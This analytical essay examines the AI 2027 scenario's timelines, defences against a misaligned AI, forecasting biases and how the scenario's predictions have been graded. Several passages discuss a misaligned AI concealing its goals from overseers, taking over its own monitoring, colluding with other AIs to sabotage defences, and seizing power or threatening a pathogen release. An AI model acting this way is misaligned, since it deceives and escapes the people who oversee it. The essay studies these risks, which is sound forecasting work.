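Rivals would gain more from a delay. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best open-source models in the scenario are one or two years behind the leaders, so they would match the Agent-5 of November 2027 by November 2029 at the latest. That leaves at least eight months before extinction in the original timeline, more than five and a half years if the timeline is stretched threefold, and more than 23 years if it is stretched tenfold. The leading AI would be more advanced by then, but a weaker system could still help people test it or prepare defences.

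This assumes that nobody stops the rivals. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) imagines that in 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy up their competitors, partner with them or crush them. A company can do this with lawyers, money and political influence. If it happened as quickly as Kokotajlo expects, the remaining rivals would have plenty of time while factories were slowly built, but they would have no powerful AI of their own.

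A longer buildout also gives people more time to discover that the AI is misaligned. If they have a chance h of proving it in any one year, the AI stays hidden for t years with probability

(1 − h)^t

Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of being discovered each year. It then has a 77% chance of staying hidden for the two and a half years in AI 2027, but only 45% for seven and a half years and 7% for 25. The chance of discovery could instead fall each year, as the AI got better at hiding and its critics lost credibility. If that chance started at 10% and halved every year, the AI would have an 81% chance of staying hidden for 25 years.

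Kokotajlo and colleagues clearly have the falling version in mind. In their 2028, critics who predicted disaster become the butt of jokes, and confidence grows with every week that passes without treachery. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Lifland suggested that AIs only somewhat superhuman might struggle to hide their methods of checking alignment for long, though a full superintelligence probably could hide them. Proof would also have to lead to action, and in the scenario's October 2027, OpenBrain already has evidence against Agent-4 when the committee votes to keep using Agent-4.

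Public trust might suffer because AI would take office jobs on schedule while the robots that were meant to make everyone rich arrived late. In the race ending, people live on a luxurious basic income by late 2029. If the buildout took ten times as long, they might wait until the 2040s for it. AI could still improve software and management in the meantime, and a slow buildout would keep many displaced office workers employed on building sites. These benefits would soften the disappointment and could be enough to maintain trust for a few extra years.

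### Why the whole story can't run in slow motion

Any delay to AI or industry in AI 2027 would give voters and officials more time to react, because elections come on fixed dates and officials keep thinking and arguing at their usual pace. The effect on the plot depends on whether AI or industry is delayed. By contrast, if AI research, factories and people all ran at a tenth of their normal speed, the order of events and the outcome would be the same.

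In the scenario's most important decision, the committee votes in October 2027 to keep using Agent-4, and humans probably lose control two months later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concludes that safety would depend on a handful of company insiders, because there would be no time for a public campaign or even legislation. Slower factories wouldn't lengthen those two months, but if AI research were ten times slower, they would become twenty, long enough for Congress to pass a law or for voters to elect a new Congress.

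Alignment researchers also need the extra time before the AI takes over its own monitoring. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year, partly because a clever AI could hide its failures until it no longer needed to. In the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China keeps control because researchers have had a decade to improve methods that still work on the final systems. A shortage of gears or car factories wouldn't give the researchers in AI 2027 that decade.

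Slower factories would also give the AI more time to think. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, or a century's worth in the first half of 2028. At that speed it would have 500 years of thought before mid-2030, 1,500 if that period were stretched threefold, and 5,000 if it were stretched tenfold. People would gain too, because they could use AI assistants. For this reason, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, social change would end up somewhere between human and AI speed. But if Agent-5 supplied most of the assistants, it would also shape what people did with the extra years.

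A very slow buildout would also delay AI progress at least slightly. Forethought points out that an industrial explosion would increase the supply of energy and computing power, which would speed up AI. It also expects some technologies to need new physical infrastructure for experiments. Agent-5 could exist in 2027 without any of this, but later systems might arrive more slowly if chip factories took longer to build. Alignment researchers and the rival would then have a better chance of catching up than the tenfold stretch implies.

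### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that humans in AI 2027 are implausibly defenceless. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he pointed out that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If medicine advances that far, people should also have much better protection against an engineered disease.

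Buterin proposes cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, constant testing for new viruses, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, early warnings and quarantine threefold, and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction, within Buterin's overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold.

In a population with no immunity or precautions, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Cutting transmission 18-fold would bring that to one or fewer, so outbreaks would stop growing, but a tenfold cut would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread. An engineered disease might be harder to stop than measles, and the AI could release several at once. But constant testing might detect the diseases before the AI triggered them, which would spoil the plan in AI 2027.

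Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because developers could use AI to find every serious bug before releasing their software. Against superhuman persuasion, people would need AI assistants that were loyal to them and ran on their own devices. Buterin doesn't expect everyone to have one in time, but thinks protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

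These defences wouldn't have to guarantee a human victory. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Agent-5 would give up years to avoid a small risk, so it is unlikely to launch an attack that might leave half its enemies alive.

In reply, Kokotajlo agreed that later AI would leave more room for defence and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. The main disagreement was over who would build the defences, since nobody in the race ending makes a powerful AI that is loyal to humans. Kokotajlo also feared that an aligned AI six months behind the leader would lose, and that a company that took the time to align its AI would probably fall more than three months behind.

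Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note, answered in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that six months shouldn't matter much, since physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would both take years. A slower buildout strengthens this point, because six months is 20% of the time between January 2028 and extinction in the original timeline, but 7% if that period is stretched threefold and 2% if it is stretched tenfold.

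But Davidson's answer still requires at least one trustworthy AI. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski, argued that if all the best AIs were working together against humans, they could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce bad ones. Davidson thought this might give them away, because human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and look for good ideas the AIs had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. Outsiders can already list reforms that OpenAI hasn't made, but few treat that as proof of bad intentions.

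Slower manufacturing would affect defenders as well as the AI. Defenders have to make filters, lamps and sensors and install them in a vast number of buildings, while an attacker needs only a laboratory and a way to release the pathogens. If the AI were willing to attack immediately, slow factories would help it. In AI 2027 it waits until robots can replace people, and replacing people is a much bigger job than improving the air in buildings. Defenders who started in 2028 could plausibly finish first, even with ordinary factories, as long as they knew they needed to and the AI didn't control the work.

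More time would help less against a robot army. In Kokotajlo's example, no AI could hack France's electricity grid, but France would still have to defeat the forces that Consensus-1 had built with the combined industry of America and China. A slower buildout would keep those forces small for longer, but they would still grow, so the delay would help France only if it used the time to build up its own forces or persuade people elsewhere to stop the buildup.

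### An AI that still needs workers

A slow buildout could restrain the AI even if nobody prepared a defence. At first the AI would need people to mine ore, repair power lines and assemble machines. If it killed them too soon, its data centres would eventually fail. Lee thinks it might have to keep people alive until the 2050s or later.

But the AI might be willing to wait that long. The tenfold stretch delays extinction by about 22 years. Even the nearest edge of the galaxy is about 25,000 light years away, so the delay would add less than 0.1% to a journey there at the speed of light. If the AI were confident that nobody would discover its plans, it would have little reason to take risks to save a couple of decades.

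The AI's confidence would depend on the chance of discovery. If that chance were a constant 10% a year, waiting 25 years would be far riskier than waiting two and a half. The AI might then try to seize power early while keeping its workers alive, perhaps by taking over governments or threatening to release a pathogen. A slower buildout would then have prevented extinction, at least for a time, but people would have lost control more openly than they do in AI 2027.

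The AI's dependence on people would also give them bargaining power. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Davidson suggested that a misaligned AI might do better by making a deal with humans and exposing the other AIs. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, doubted that humans would credibly offer it enough. Humans would have more to offer while the AI still needed their mines and power stations, and less as robots took over the work. They would first have to realise that the AI was misaligned, but in the race ending, the workers on Agent-5's building sites think they have well-paid jobs with a company they can trust.

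## Why a scenario's dates run earlier than a forecast's

Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected AI to develop later than it does in their story. When they published AI 2027 in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The year 2027 was their mode, the single most likely date.

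The most likely year for an event can be years earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 17% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 7% in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and there is a 78% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

### Which parts the authors thought likely

The team began drafting in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. The table shows how the two authors' medians have moved.

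| | First draft, January 2024 | Publication, April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2038 | 2031 | January 2035 |

AI 2027 kept its 2027 dates partly because a detailed story is hard to rewrite. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 only two months before publication. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes. Computing figures were easier to adjust, and the team mostly copied those from its separate forecast.

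In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian* and others had compared its old mode with its new median, which exaggerated how far the authors had changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication. The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Lifland also told AXRP that the team tried to write what they thought most probable for the main points, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how involved the government gets. They filled in the details knowing that each one would probably be wrong. The next table combines this account with what Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the scenario.

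| Part of AI 2027 | How likely its authors thought it |
|---|---|
| AGI in 2027 | The most likely year, but earlier than their medians |
| The pace of AI progress during 2027 | Roughly their median guess, though five times slower or faster was plausible |
| Misaligned AI and heavy government involvement | The most likely version |
| The AI's exact goals | Perhaps 10% or 20% |
| Factory conversion at five times wartime speed | A reasonable guess, but very uncertain |
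| About two years from superintelligence to takeover | No strong view |

The range for AI progress is symmetric in speed, but it allows for much longer delays than early finishes. If a year of progress happened five times faster, it would take about ten weeks and finish less than ten months early. If it happened five times more slowly, it would finish four years late. The robot factories depend on this progress, so any delay to AI delays them too, and they can also be delayed for other reasons.

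### Adding up the most likely times

A lognormal distribution is a simple way to describe times that can run over by much more than they can fall short. The logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so a stage of work is as likely to take more than twice its median time as less than half of it. If the median is m and σ measures the spread, then

mode = m · e^(−σ²)

mean = m · e^(σ²/2)

An industrial buildout might have four consecutive stages, such as designing a robot, refitting the factories, expanding the supply of parts and raising output. If each stage has a median duration of six months and a σ of 0.8, it will take between 2.7 and 13.4 months about two-thirds of the time.

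| | One stage | Four stages added together |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely time | 3.2 months | 13 months |
| Median | 6 months | 24 months |
| Mean | 8.3 months | 33 months |

A writer who picks the most likely outcome at each stage has this project finished in 13 months, while someone who plans for the average allows 33. This 20-month gap can arise even if the two agree completely on the odds at every stage.

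Of the three totals, only the sum of the means is sure to be right for the whole project, because means add up and medians and modes generally don't. If the four stages vary independently, the project's median length is about 29 months and its most likely length is about 24 months. The 13-month story is therefore much too early even as an estimate of the most likely finishing date. Each stage has a 21% chance of finishing within its most likely time, but the project has only about a 2% chance of finishing within 13 months.

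The writer's dates are more likely to hold if all four stages speed up or slow down together. If a single cause stretched or shortened every stage in the same proportion, the total would have a mode of 13 months, a median of 24 and a mean of 33, as in the table, and the chance of finishing within 13 months would rise to 21%. This is closer to AI 2027, in which the same superintelligence manages every stage, so a better manager would shorten them all. But a shortage of gears would delay the robots without slowing the design work.

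Kokotajlo and colleagues say they chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, so they can't simply have added up the shortest plausible steps. They have published no similar check on their dates for the robot factories. The method of calculating a date can matter. The AI Futures Project reports that in its computer model of AI progress, setting every input to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many simulations in which the inputs vary.

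Forecasters can also leave out a stage. Until recently, the project's model didn't allow for the time developers need to retrain an AI after finding better algorithms, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). To allow for other forgotten steps, one of the project's forecasters now sets a minimum of six months between automated coding and AGI in a quarter of simulations. Lifland had already made a cruder correction for AI 2027. The model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

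### Shocks that never make it into the story

An event with a 3% chance of happening in any month will probably not happen this month or next month. Lifland used this example to explain to AXRP why the team tried not to write down the most likely event every time. Over the 30 months from January 2028 to mid-2030, when most of the building takes place, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

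A writer who considers each month separately would include no strange events. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more of them, although critics could then have attacked any particular one as unlikely.

Kokotajlo and colleagues made a similar point in a follow-up post soon after publication. A reader called Yitzi had written an alternative scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. They replied that this could happen, and that such shocks were part of the reason their medians were later than their mode. Their example gave each of three shocks a 30% chance. If the shocks are independent, the possibilities are:

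| Number of shocks | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| One | 44%, or 15% for each particular shock |
| Two | 19% |
| Three | 3% |

The most likely single scenario has no shocks, even though there is a 66% chance of at least one. A scenario with no shocks is more than twice as likely as one with only a market crash, only a war, or only unrest.

These shocks wouldn't be independent, since a war over Taiwan would almost certainly hurt the stock market. If the three always came together, the chance of none occurring would be 70%. The authors' argument that at least one is more likely than not therefore depends on the shocks being fairly independent.

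Max Harms called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Harms admires the scenario and thinks 2028 is the most likely year for losing control of AI, but objects that events can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. A hardware breakthrough might bring it forward somewhat, but strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could postpone it for a very long time. Harms sees the same lopsided pattern on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where the most likely date for AGI was around the end of 2027 and the median was 2031.

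Harms doesn't know how to fix this inside a story. Adding a few strange events would make AI 2027 more realistic in general, but the particular events would probably be wrong. Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario and think it too fast, and wished the authors had warned them more visibly. The main warning was originally in a footnote, and in November 2025 the authors added a paragraph about it to the introduction.

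Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that many of Harms's points were good, but they expected at least some shocks to delay AI very little. They considered a forecast by the writer Azeem Azhar that American tariffs could make a leading AI data centre 15% to 17% more expensive. Because the computing power used to train the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, they thought the tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most. Even that limit seems high, since at fourfold growth a developer whose hardware costs 17% more loses only about six weeks.

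Factories have less protection from delays. If a robot economy doubled once a year, a 17% rise in costs would set it back by nearly three months. A blockade that cut off magnets could stop robot production, and earlier growth would not shorten the wait.

The newest forecasts deliberately leave out political delays. Since the summer of 2026, the dates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. An estimate of when AGI will actually arrive would need to add those delays, even to the median date.

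### Multiplying the steps

A writer can also reach an unlikely ending by way of likely steps. Suppose a story needs five things to happen and each has a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Each step was the right one to write because it was more likely than not, but the odds are still about five to one against all of them happening.

The exact rule is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second if the first has happened, and so on:

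P(A₁ and A₂ and … A₅) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ given A₁) · … · P(A₅ given A₁ to A₄)

If the first of five steps has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 46%. Many steps in AI 2027 are related in this way. An AI that could run a car plant could probably also organise the plant's suppliers, and a government that trusted it with the first factory would be more willing to let it build the second.

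The 17% is also the chance of reaching the outcome in one particular way, and the chance of reaching it in any way may be much higher. Special economic zones, for example, are only one way to get robot factories built quickly. If there were still a 30% chance of reaching the same outcome another way after a step failed, the total would be 42%. A step that misses its deadline may also happen a year later, so the scenario could be right about the outcome even if its dates are wrong.

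The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, multiplied much lower probabilities. He called the story a "house of improbable longshots", including reliable AI agents, new ways for AI to think and remember, and machines that choose to turn on people. In a footnote, he also objected to how easily car factories are converted in the story. He supposed the story needed eight such longshots, gave each a 5% chance and treated them as independent "for simplicity". This gave 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 26 billion, which he called indistinguishable from zero.

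That number is so small almost entirely because it assumes the conditions are independent. If the first condition had a 5% chance and each of the others had a 50% chance once the earlier ones were in place, the answer would be one in 2,560, which is ten million times higher. One of the unlikely conditions has also since been met. Marcus doubted that agents would soon be of real help in AI research, but Kokotajlo's median estimate in summer 2026 was that AI already made software engineers at the leading companies work twice as fast.

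Marcus is also inconsistent about what happens when a condition fails. He writes in one place that a late step delays the whole timeline, and in another that a single missing step makes the entire scenario fail. Multiplying the probabilities, as he does, fits only the second claim. The result is the chance that the race ending happens in every detail, including creatures bred from humans living like pets by 2035. The chance that AI takes control in some other way, or that factories spread quickly under human direction, must be higher.

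His calculation is a stronger reason to doubt that the whole story will happen than to dismiss concerns about part of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wouldn't defend the whole story either, since they describe it as one of many possible futures.

### Why details persuade

Marcus compares AI 2027 to an experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, about 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

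Experts commit the conjunction fallacy too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. An invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the longer story easier to believe. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "a break without an invasion".

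The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that imagining scenarios could distort experts' forecasts. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts on Canada and Japan estimated the probabilities of several possible futures for those countries. After Tetlock had them imagine in more detail how each future might come about, they gave higher probabilities, even to futures that excluded one another, and the totals came to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among experts who were open to many different ideas, who were usually the better forecasters.

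The AI 2027 team did a great deal of this kind of imagining, writing several full drafts, exploring other branches and running about 25 tabletop exercises. If this had inflated their confidence in early AGI, their medians should have moved earlier. Lifland's moved from 2038 to 2031, but Kokotajlo's moved one year in the opposite direction over the same period. Lifland attributes part of his change to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, and most of the rest to early versions of the team's model and better AI test results than expected. The record is too short, and the changes had too many other causes, to show whether Tetlock's effect contributed.

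Marcus thinks AI 2027 is convincing more because of its writing than its forecasting. When Agent-3 appears, for instance, the president gets a briefing on it, but readers learn little about how anyone could build it. Each new agent is more impressive than the last, and Marcus finds no real mechanism connecting them. He calls the appendix on automated coding thoughtful, but says it shows at most that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, long before robots or extinction.

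Lifland's account supports some of this. The team forecast when AI would arrive and how quickly it would improve, but finished these forecasts rather late. Lifland told AXRP that they mainly explained the team's reasoning and had only a limited influence on the story, such as on the spacing between milestones. The team also chose the scenario form partly because a story feels more real than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that readers should be more careful when a story feels real.

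But Kokotajlo and colleagues have a reasonable defence of detail. They write that a concrete story made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, and that it lets other people point to the step they disagree with. For example, readers can compare the scenario's million robots a month with the production of cars, gears or tanks, which they couldn't do if it had said only that AI would transform industry. They can use the detail for this without treating it as evidence that the event will happen.

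### Plans and past projects

Harms also accuses AI 2027 of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but took 55. In further experiments, people thought mainly about how their plan would unfold and paid little attention to their past experience. When they did remember an earlier delay, they often put it down to a one-off cause.

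AI 2027's step-by-step method looks much like the students' thinking. However, Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated only their own completion times, not other people's. The AI 2027 team was predicting what companies, governments and machines would do, not when it would finish its own work. Its members also dreaded the result, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for their dates. The study therefore supports Harms's worry about the method more than a charge of ordinary optimism.

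The order in which people imagine events may also affect the dates they predict. *Backward planning* reports four experiments in which people who planned a task from finish to start predicted that it would take longer than people who planned forwards or in any order they liked, apparently because planning backwards made them notice more obstacles and interruptions. AI 2027's authors wrote forwards from mid-2025. If they had started with a million robots a month in December 2028 and worked backwards, they would have had to ask when the last factory opened, when its machines arrived and when someone ordered them.

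Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed a more thorough remedy, which became known as reference-class forecasting. A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to estimate how long a new one will take. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article from the Project Management Institute, describes the method in three steps:

1. Collect past projects similar to the new one.
2. Work out how their costs or completion times were distributed.
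3. Compare the new project with that distribution.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, supplied much of the data. In 2002 he and colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nine out of ten went over budget. On average, costs exceeded estimates by 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg turned such figures into a simple correction. Under it, a British railway planner would add 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

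The Edinburgh tram was an early test of Flyvbjerg's method, which bases estimates on the outcomes of past projects. The tram's planners expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for problems. Flyvbjerg's method raised that to £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line eventually cost £776 million, nearly twice the higher estimate, and opened three years late.

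These results are about budgets more than dates, and they come from projects that people planned in the usual way. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about the new one, but only if the new project is "broadly similar" to the old ones, and no superintelligence has ever run a project. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting a third world war, but say it departs even further from past cases. They compare estimating the growth of a robot economy to the inventors of the steam engine guessing how quickly a modern car factory could make its own weight in cars.

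A forecaster can still separate the part of the problem that has historical precedent from the part that doesn't. At the growth rates of Epoch AI's four wartime expansions, the median time for a tenfold rise in output is 22.5 months. AI 2027's fivefold speed-up would cut that to 4.5 months, about the time the slowdown ending allows, so the dispute is about the speed-up.

Nobody knows what the speed-up would be, and choosing one value for it hides most of the possible delay. If speed-ups of 1.5, 3 and 5 are equally likely, the tenfold expansion takes 15, 7.5 or 4.5 months, for an average of nine. Kokotajlo would object that five should be the minimum, but adding an equally likely speed-up of 10 lowers the average only to 7.3 months. Even an infinitely fast AI could save only 4.5 months relative to the scenario, while a speed-up of 1.5 would add more than ten.

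## Scoring a scenario when events arrive late

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy in AI 2027, so it is fair to grade the scenario, and they have been doing so themselves since February 2026. Their method allows for wrong dates. They write a detailed story, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story and adjust the remaining dates to match.

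### The authors' grades

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, gave the scenario its first grades. It compares the pace of each quantitative measure with the pace in the scenario, so 1 means exactly as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaged by category, these measures moved at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace in 2025, which the project summarises as roughly 65%.

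| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Rapid growth | 1.04 times the pace of the team's central projection |
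| Largest training run | Substantial growth | Probably no larger than one from February 2025 |

The coding-task result would have been 0.66 if the project had used the graph it originally published, which contained an error. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. A simple mean of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project instead averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven predictions, would not dominate the grade.

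Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. AI companies' revenue was about twice what respondents predicted.

The most disputed grade was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. Readers who had watched coding tools improve quickly were surprised that it scored so badly. In the comments, the AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate had been too high because it made the estimate before the evaluator METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about as high as it had thought uplift was in early 2025. It agreed that the grade was "arguably" too harsh.

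Suppose a scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, but it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.2. A grader who compares levels will find that uplift has only reached the scenario's starting point, while one who compares growth will find the full predicted rise. The level matters more for predicting when AI will reach a given threshold, and growth matters more for judging whether AI is improving as quickly as the authors thought. Grades for the robot claims will also depend on which figures the grader uses, since counts of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 already differ by a factor of two.

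In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its pace estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions. The biggest error was now in the prediction for public awareness of AI, which hadn't grown at all in the survey the project was using. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project conceded that it perhaps should have left this measure out of the pace estimate, because AI doesn't advance faster when more people know about it.

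The AI Futures Project also grades the story's events. Most of those for 2025 happened on schedule, but the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas AI 2027 has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, but as far as the project could tell in August, that hadn't happened. The chapter was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind.

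### The dates move back towards 2027

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. The main milestone in the table is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Published in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is 2029, Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
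| April | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
| July | Superintelligence arrives in 2030 in Plan A's world if governments don't intervene |
| August | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is November 2027, Lifland's is January 2030 |
| November | All the authors of the update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August figures from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The July date is the AI Futures Project's assumption for a world without its recommended plan.

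Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They call AI researchers superhuman if a company would choose them alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Most of this change came from one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, a closely related measure, uplift, had been among the furthest behind, and even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an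 effect this large by November below 4%. The estimate covers a single company and is uncertain, since METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The earlier superintelligence arrives, the harder the factory claims are to meet, because robot makers have less time to expand before demand surges. If superintelligence does arrive around the end of 2027, the growth needed to reach a million humanoid robots a month will be back to about 60-fold.

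### What the grades leave out

All these grades concern software, revenue, computing power and politics. The scenario has no robot factories before 2028, so even a perfect score so far would be weak evidence about how fast anyone could build them. The team has also worked less on this part. When a reader asked how soon advanced AI would solve real-world problems, such as curing diseases, the team replied in the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had put "much less effort" into such predictions because fewer decisions depend on them.

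Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a related objection to the November update. METR's evidence is about AI speeding up AI research. Many sceptics accept that this might happen but think the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, will be slow because it needs data from outside AI research. METR didn't study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection is even stronger for factories, which come a step later and need gears and machine tools as well as data.

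Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until AI has a particular ability, until it affects the physical world, until humans can no longer change course, and until everyone is dead. In AI 2027, humans pass the point of no return before AI has much physical impact. If factories are built later than the scenario predicts, only some of these dates have to change.

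### Scoring the dynamics

The dynamics of a scenario are its claims about what causes what and in which order, while its timing is how long each step takes. A grader can score the dynamics by recording whether each event happens in the stated order and for the stated reason. For the buildout, that might look like this:

| Claim in AI 2027 | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes before mass production of robots | Output jumps after AI takes over the planning | Output reaches a million a month through ordinary growth |
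| AI management makes conversion fast | AI-run projects finish much sooner than similar human-run ones | Fast projects owe their speed to money or existing suppliers |
| Fear of a rival leads governments to waive rules | Officials cite the rival's weapons or factories | Governments keep the rules, or waive them for unrelated reasons |
| Robots build more factories | Growth continues after human workers run out | Growth slows when human workers run out |

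The reason needs its own column because an event can happen on time but for a different reason than the scenario gave. Epoch AI notes that extending recent growth would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, though it considers that projection very speculative. If the industry came close to that number without superintelligence, the robots AI 2027 predicted would exist, but its explanation for them would be wrong.

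The grades for 2026 already include one success and one failure of this kind. AI is speeding up AI research, which causes the rapid progress in the scenario. But AI 2027 has China reorganising its AI industry before the speedup gets this large, and the speedup appears to have come first.

### Scoring the timing

For timing, the grader can calculate a pace ratio for each kind of activity:

pace ratio = time the step takes in the scenario / time it takes in reality

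If a conversion that takes five months in the story takes 20 in reality, its ratio is 25%. The grader can sometimes put an upper limit on the ratio before a step is finished. If a step that takes a year in the story is still unfinished after three, its ratio can't be more than 33%.

Each step should be timed from when the previous step actually happens. Otherwise, a two-year delay in AI would make the factories look two years late even if builders put them up as fast as AI 2027 predicted.

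A single ratio for the whole scenario hides these differences. The AI Futures Project converts a ratio into a new date by dividing the time from April 2025 to the event's date in the scenario by that ratio. At 75%, an event set at the start of 2027 moves to the middle of that year. This works for one kind of activity, but a single ratio could not date both software and factory events correctly if software ran at 65% of the scenario's pace and factories at only 20%. The 20% is hypothetical. The scenario assumes that superintelligent managers convert factories five times as fast as people did in the Second World War, so the ratio would be 20% if they only matched the wartime pace.

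The table uses the race ending and assumes that construction starts in January 2028.

| Event | AI 2027 | Everything at 65% | Software at 65%, factories at 20% | Software on time, factories at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Start of 2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 | Start of 2028 |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Start of 2031 | Mid-2034 | End of 2032 |
| Human extinction | Mid-2030 | Spring 2033 | End of 2041 | Mid-2040 |

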